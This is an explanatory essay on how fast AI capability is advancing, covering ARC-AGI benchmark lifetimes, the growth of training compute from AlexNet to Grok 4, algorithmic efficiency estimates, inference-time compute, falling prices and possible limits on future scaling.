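People often cite the ARC-AGI benchmarks as an example of tests that AI systems master in less and less time. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Kirgis reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 100% on this first test by March 2026, a little over six years after it appeared.

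ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues report that leading AI systems scored under 5% at its release, while people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes. A year later, Kirgis described rapid progress on it too.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people can solve all of the games, while the best AI score at release was 0.5%. The foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra also scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, but the foundation treats the 62.7% from the standard software as the fair comparison with other models. Astra's two scores differ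 by 37.2 points, more than the 32.5 points between Opus 5's score and Astra's lower one.

These shorter lives could mean that AI is improving faster, but they could also result from how the tests are designed. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's score rises from 5% to 95% when its ability rises by 5.9 divided by the benchmark's slope. If ability rises by a constant 0.55 units a year, this takes almost eleven years on a benchmark with a slope of 1, like WinoGrande, and about two years on one with a slope of 5. If designers now write questions that are more alike in difficulty, which makes the slope steeper, their tests will saturate sooner even if AI is improving no faster.

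Tests made by removing every question that existing models can answer, such as Humanity's Last Exam, may also saturate quickly, because some of the remaining questions are only slightly too hard for those models. The ARC-AGI tests differ in format as well as difficulty, so their lifetimes can't show how much of the change in lifetime comes from faster progress. The index and time horizons are better evidence because they measure successive models on one scale.

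### What the measurements leave out

Neither scale measures progress between 2012 and 2018 well. Epoch AI's analysis starts in December 2021, and METR's starts with GPT-2 in 2019 but includes very few models from before 2023. AlexNet and AlphaGo could not attempt any of the tasks. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 therefore compares it with the few years just before, and cannot show that AI advanced faster in 2025 than in the years of AlexNet and AlphaGo. Researchers can, however, compare training compute over the whole period, because they can count the operations used to train AlexNet and GPT-5 in the same way.

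## How much of the progress came from more computing power

GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much training compute as AlexNet. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, except the one for AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

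| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | About 2 × 10²³ | 400,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 140,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

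In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known by compute. Newer models may have used more, but companies rarely publish the figure. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the number of chips and the length of training, and labels the result low-precision. For some other models it has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

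Errors of that size matter little over such a long period. A ratio of 45 million is about 2^25.4, or 25.4 doublings, and 125 months passed between AlexNet and GPT-4:

125 / 25.4 ≈ 4.9 months per doubling

That is growth of about 5.4 times a year. If the GPT-4 estimate were off by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 4.6 and 5.3 months.

SB-LM, a 2007 language model in Epoch AI's table, was trained with three times as much compute as AlexNet. AlexNet's success therefore depended on both the amount of computing power and how well it was used.

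### Faster growth since 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems and fitted trends to them. The table compares their results with others.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Most notable systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Unusually large systems | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
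| AlexNet to GPT-4 | 2012–2023 | 4.9 months | 5.4 times |
| Leading language models | Since 2020 | About 5 months | About 5 times |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computer chips improved. Since then it has grown much faster, mainly because companies have spent more. The last row is from Epoch AI, which gives a 90% range of four to six times a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI recommends using four to five times a year.

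Sevilla and colleagues also explain why two earlier studies disagreed about how fast training compute was growing. An OpenAI analysis found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a later study found that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. The first period ended and the second began shortly after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI reports that AlphaGo Zero and a slightly earlier version, AlphaGo Master, used over ten times as much compute as any previous system. This unusually large project by one company made growth look much faster before 2018 and much slower afterwards.

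In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd divides the growth in computing power into three parts. Each year, spending grew about 2.5-fold, chips became 1.3 times as powerful, and adapting them to AI made them another 1.3 times as effective. Together these multiply to about 4.2 times a year, with spending responsible for almost two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs rose at a similar rate, 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

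### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared how much training compute later image networks needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown trained each network only until it reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their own copy of AlexNet. A network's training compute is the number of operations in one pass through the training photographs, multiplied by the number of passes.

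| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per pass than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes to match AlexNet's accuracy that training took less compute overall. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Chips improving at the traditional rate would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

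The exact figure depends on how long the original researchers trained AlexNet. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if they had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, because it measures only the gains made after a system first reaches a given level of performance. It therefore leaves out the progress AlexNet itself made, even though the programs of 2011 might have needed vastly more compute to match its accuracy.

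Progress was faster on some other tasks. Translation programs needed 61 times less compute after three years. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the compute, and OpenAI's retrained Dota network used a fifth as much as the original. The last two gains each came from one team improving its own recent work, so they are poor guides to the long-term rate.

Later researchers fitted formulas to the results of many published models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, with a range of four to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a range of five to 14. At these rates, the compute needed falls each year by a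 factor of about 2.5 for image classification and 2.8 for language models.

### Dividing the credit

To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, researchers need to know how much compute helps when the methods stay the same. In their paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues measured this with Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same methods and data. They used the formula

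ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model's ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k comes from the Llama models. Given k, any improvement in the leading models that compute can't explain must come from a rise in b.

The last column below combines their results with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year. For the first Llama generation, for example, growth in compute adds 0.29 (0.18 × ln 5) to ability each year, and better methods add 0.30.

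| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 33% |

More training compute probably explains between a third and just over half of recent progress on language benchmarks. The true range is wider because each estimated efficiency gain has its own margin of error. Together, the estimates for the three generations are consistent with anything from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold gain each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year, but they are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which raises that estimate. They found a gain of about ninefold a year when they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable.

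This method credits "better methods" with everything that training compute doesn't explain, including better training data. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, but good evidence contradicts this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements in small models. Those improvements, together with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from replacing older networks, such as the LSTM in OpenAI Five, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

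Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a small training run but saves 95% in a run 10,000 times larger. A company that uses it only in small models gains a factor of two in efficiency, while a company that also scales up gains a factor of 20. The extra factor of ten required both the design and the larger budget, so it can't be attributed to either alone. The same problem arises in the history of the field, because researchers usually introduced new methods and larger training runs together.

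The two kinds of growth multiply. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold and efficiency on ImageNet grew 25-fold:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown multiply the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. They estimate that someone using the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute to match the largest systems of 2018. They describe this estimate as speculative because it applies an efficiency gain measured on image classification to games and language. Todd does the same calculation for recent language models, multiplying a fourfold yearly increase in compute by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency to get a twelvefold yearly increase in effective compute.

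### Compute spent on answers

Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does each time someone uses it. That omission mattered little for AlexNet, which classified a photograph in a single pass, but reasoning models can use very different amounts of computation on the same question. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour, or 10,000 tokens. OpenAI says that the models behind its claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, produced more than 100 billion tokens, which is equivalent to over 1,100 years of thinking at 10,000 tokens an hour.

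Comparing scores from different years may mean comparing a quick answer with a very long attempt. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that extra computing time while answering could sometimes make a model perform as well as one trained with 100 times more compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of computing for each question, or show how their scores change as that amount rises, but most published scores don't meet either condition.

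The extra compute that models use to produce answers may help explain why progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's index of model ability began to rise nearly twice as fast that April, while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. The index therefore rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute before then and about 22 points afterwards, but this comparison doesn't count the compute used to produce answers.

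For a time, companies could also increase the compute they used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so they could expand it enormously without a larger total budget. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for the reinforcement learning of R1, its first well-known reasoning model. Todd says reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total.

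### Falling prices and rising costs

If efficiency triples every year, training a model to a fixed level of ability takes 1/81 as much compute after four years. Matching an old result therefore becomes cheaper, but new records become more expensive because the cost of training the most expensive models rises 33-fold over the same four years, at Cottier and colleagues' rate.

Todd estimates that the final training run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million. Two years later, DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on the final run for DeepSeek-V3, a significantly better model. The most advanced models, however, became more expensive, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts their cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

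Estimates of how fast customer prices have fallen vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, while Zhu looks at list prices across the whole market and adjusts them for ability. Developers barely changed the prices of existing models during the period Zhu studied. Adjusted prices fell because new models were more capable but cost about the same, though there was no clear fall in the first half of 2026.

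Both figures are prices per token, and a reasoning model may use many more tokens. If the price per token falls by 40% but a model uses twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. The evidence is weak either way, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

### If budgets stop growing so fast

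Because so much of the growth in compute came from higher spending, that growth must slow when companies can no longer multiply their budgets. Money is not yet the tightest limit. Todd reports that leading AI companies earn over $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the $10 billion training runs that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has projected. The largest known data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of its maximum speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks.

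Physical limits are harder to remove:

- **Chips.** AI already takes up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Once AI has taken over the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks this could limit growth in the number of chips to 20% a year from 2029. With chips also becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year.
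- **Electricity.** At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would need 40%.
- **Time.** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, so this source of growth will end.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how a slowdown in compute growth would affect progress. With their average k of 0.168, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 to ability each year, and better methods add another 0.30. If compute grew by only 50% a year, it would add 0.07. Total progress would fall from 0.57 a year to 0.37, so what now takes two years would take about three. Todd estimates it would take three to five.

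Better methods may also become harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can keep hiring at that rate for long. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow the search for new methods. If the yearly gain from better methods halved as well, two years of progress at the current rate would take more than five years.

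Better methods would have to make up the difference for overall progress to continue at its current speed. By the same formula, efficiency would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast as it does now, with a range of 1.4 to 1.9 based on the estimates of k from the three Llama generations. A single discovery as important as the transformer could do this for a while, and so could AI systems that speed up research.

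There is some evidence that AI already speeds up research. 80,000 Hours reports that in Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speedup in coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The AI Futures Project more cautiously estimates that AI makes coders at AI companies about twice as productive. If coding were half of the work, a fourfold speedup in coding would make research as a whole 1.6 times as fast, and a twofold speedup would make it 1.3 times as fast.

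Those figures are close to what would be needed to offset the slowdown, but METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Faster coding also doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for chips. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which would more than offset the slowdown if the estimate is right.
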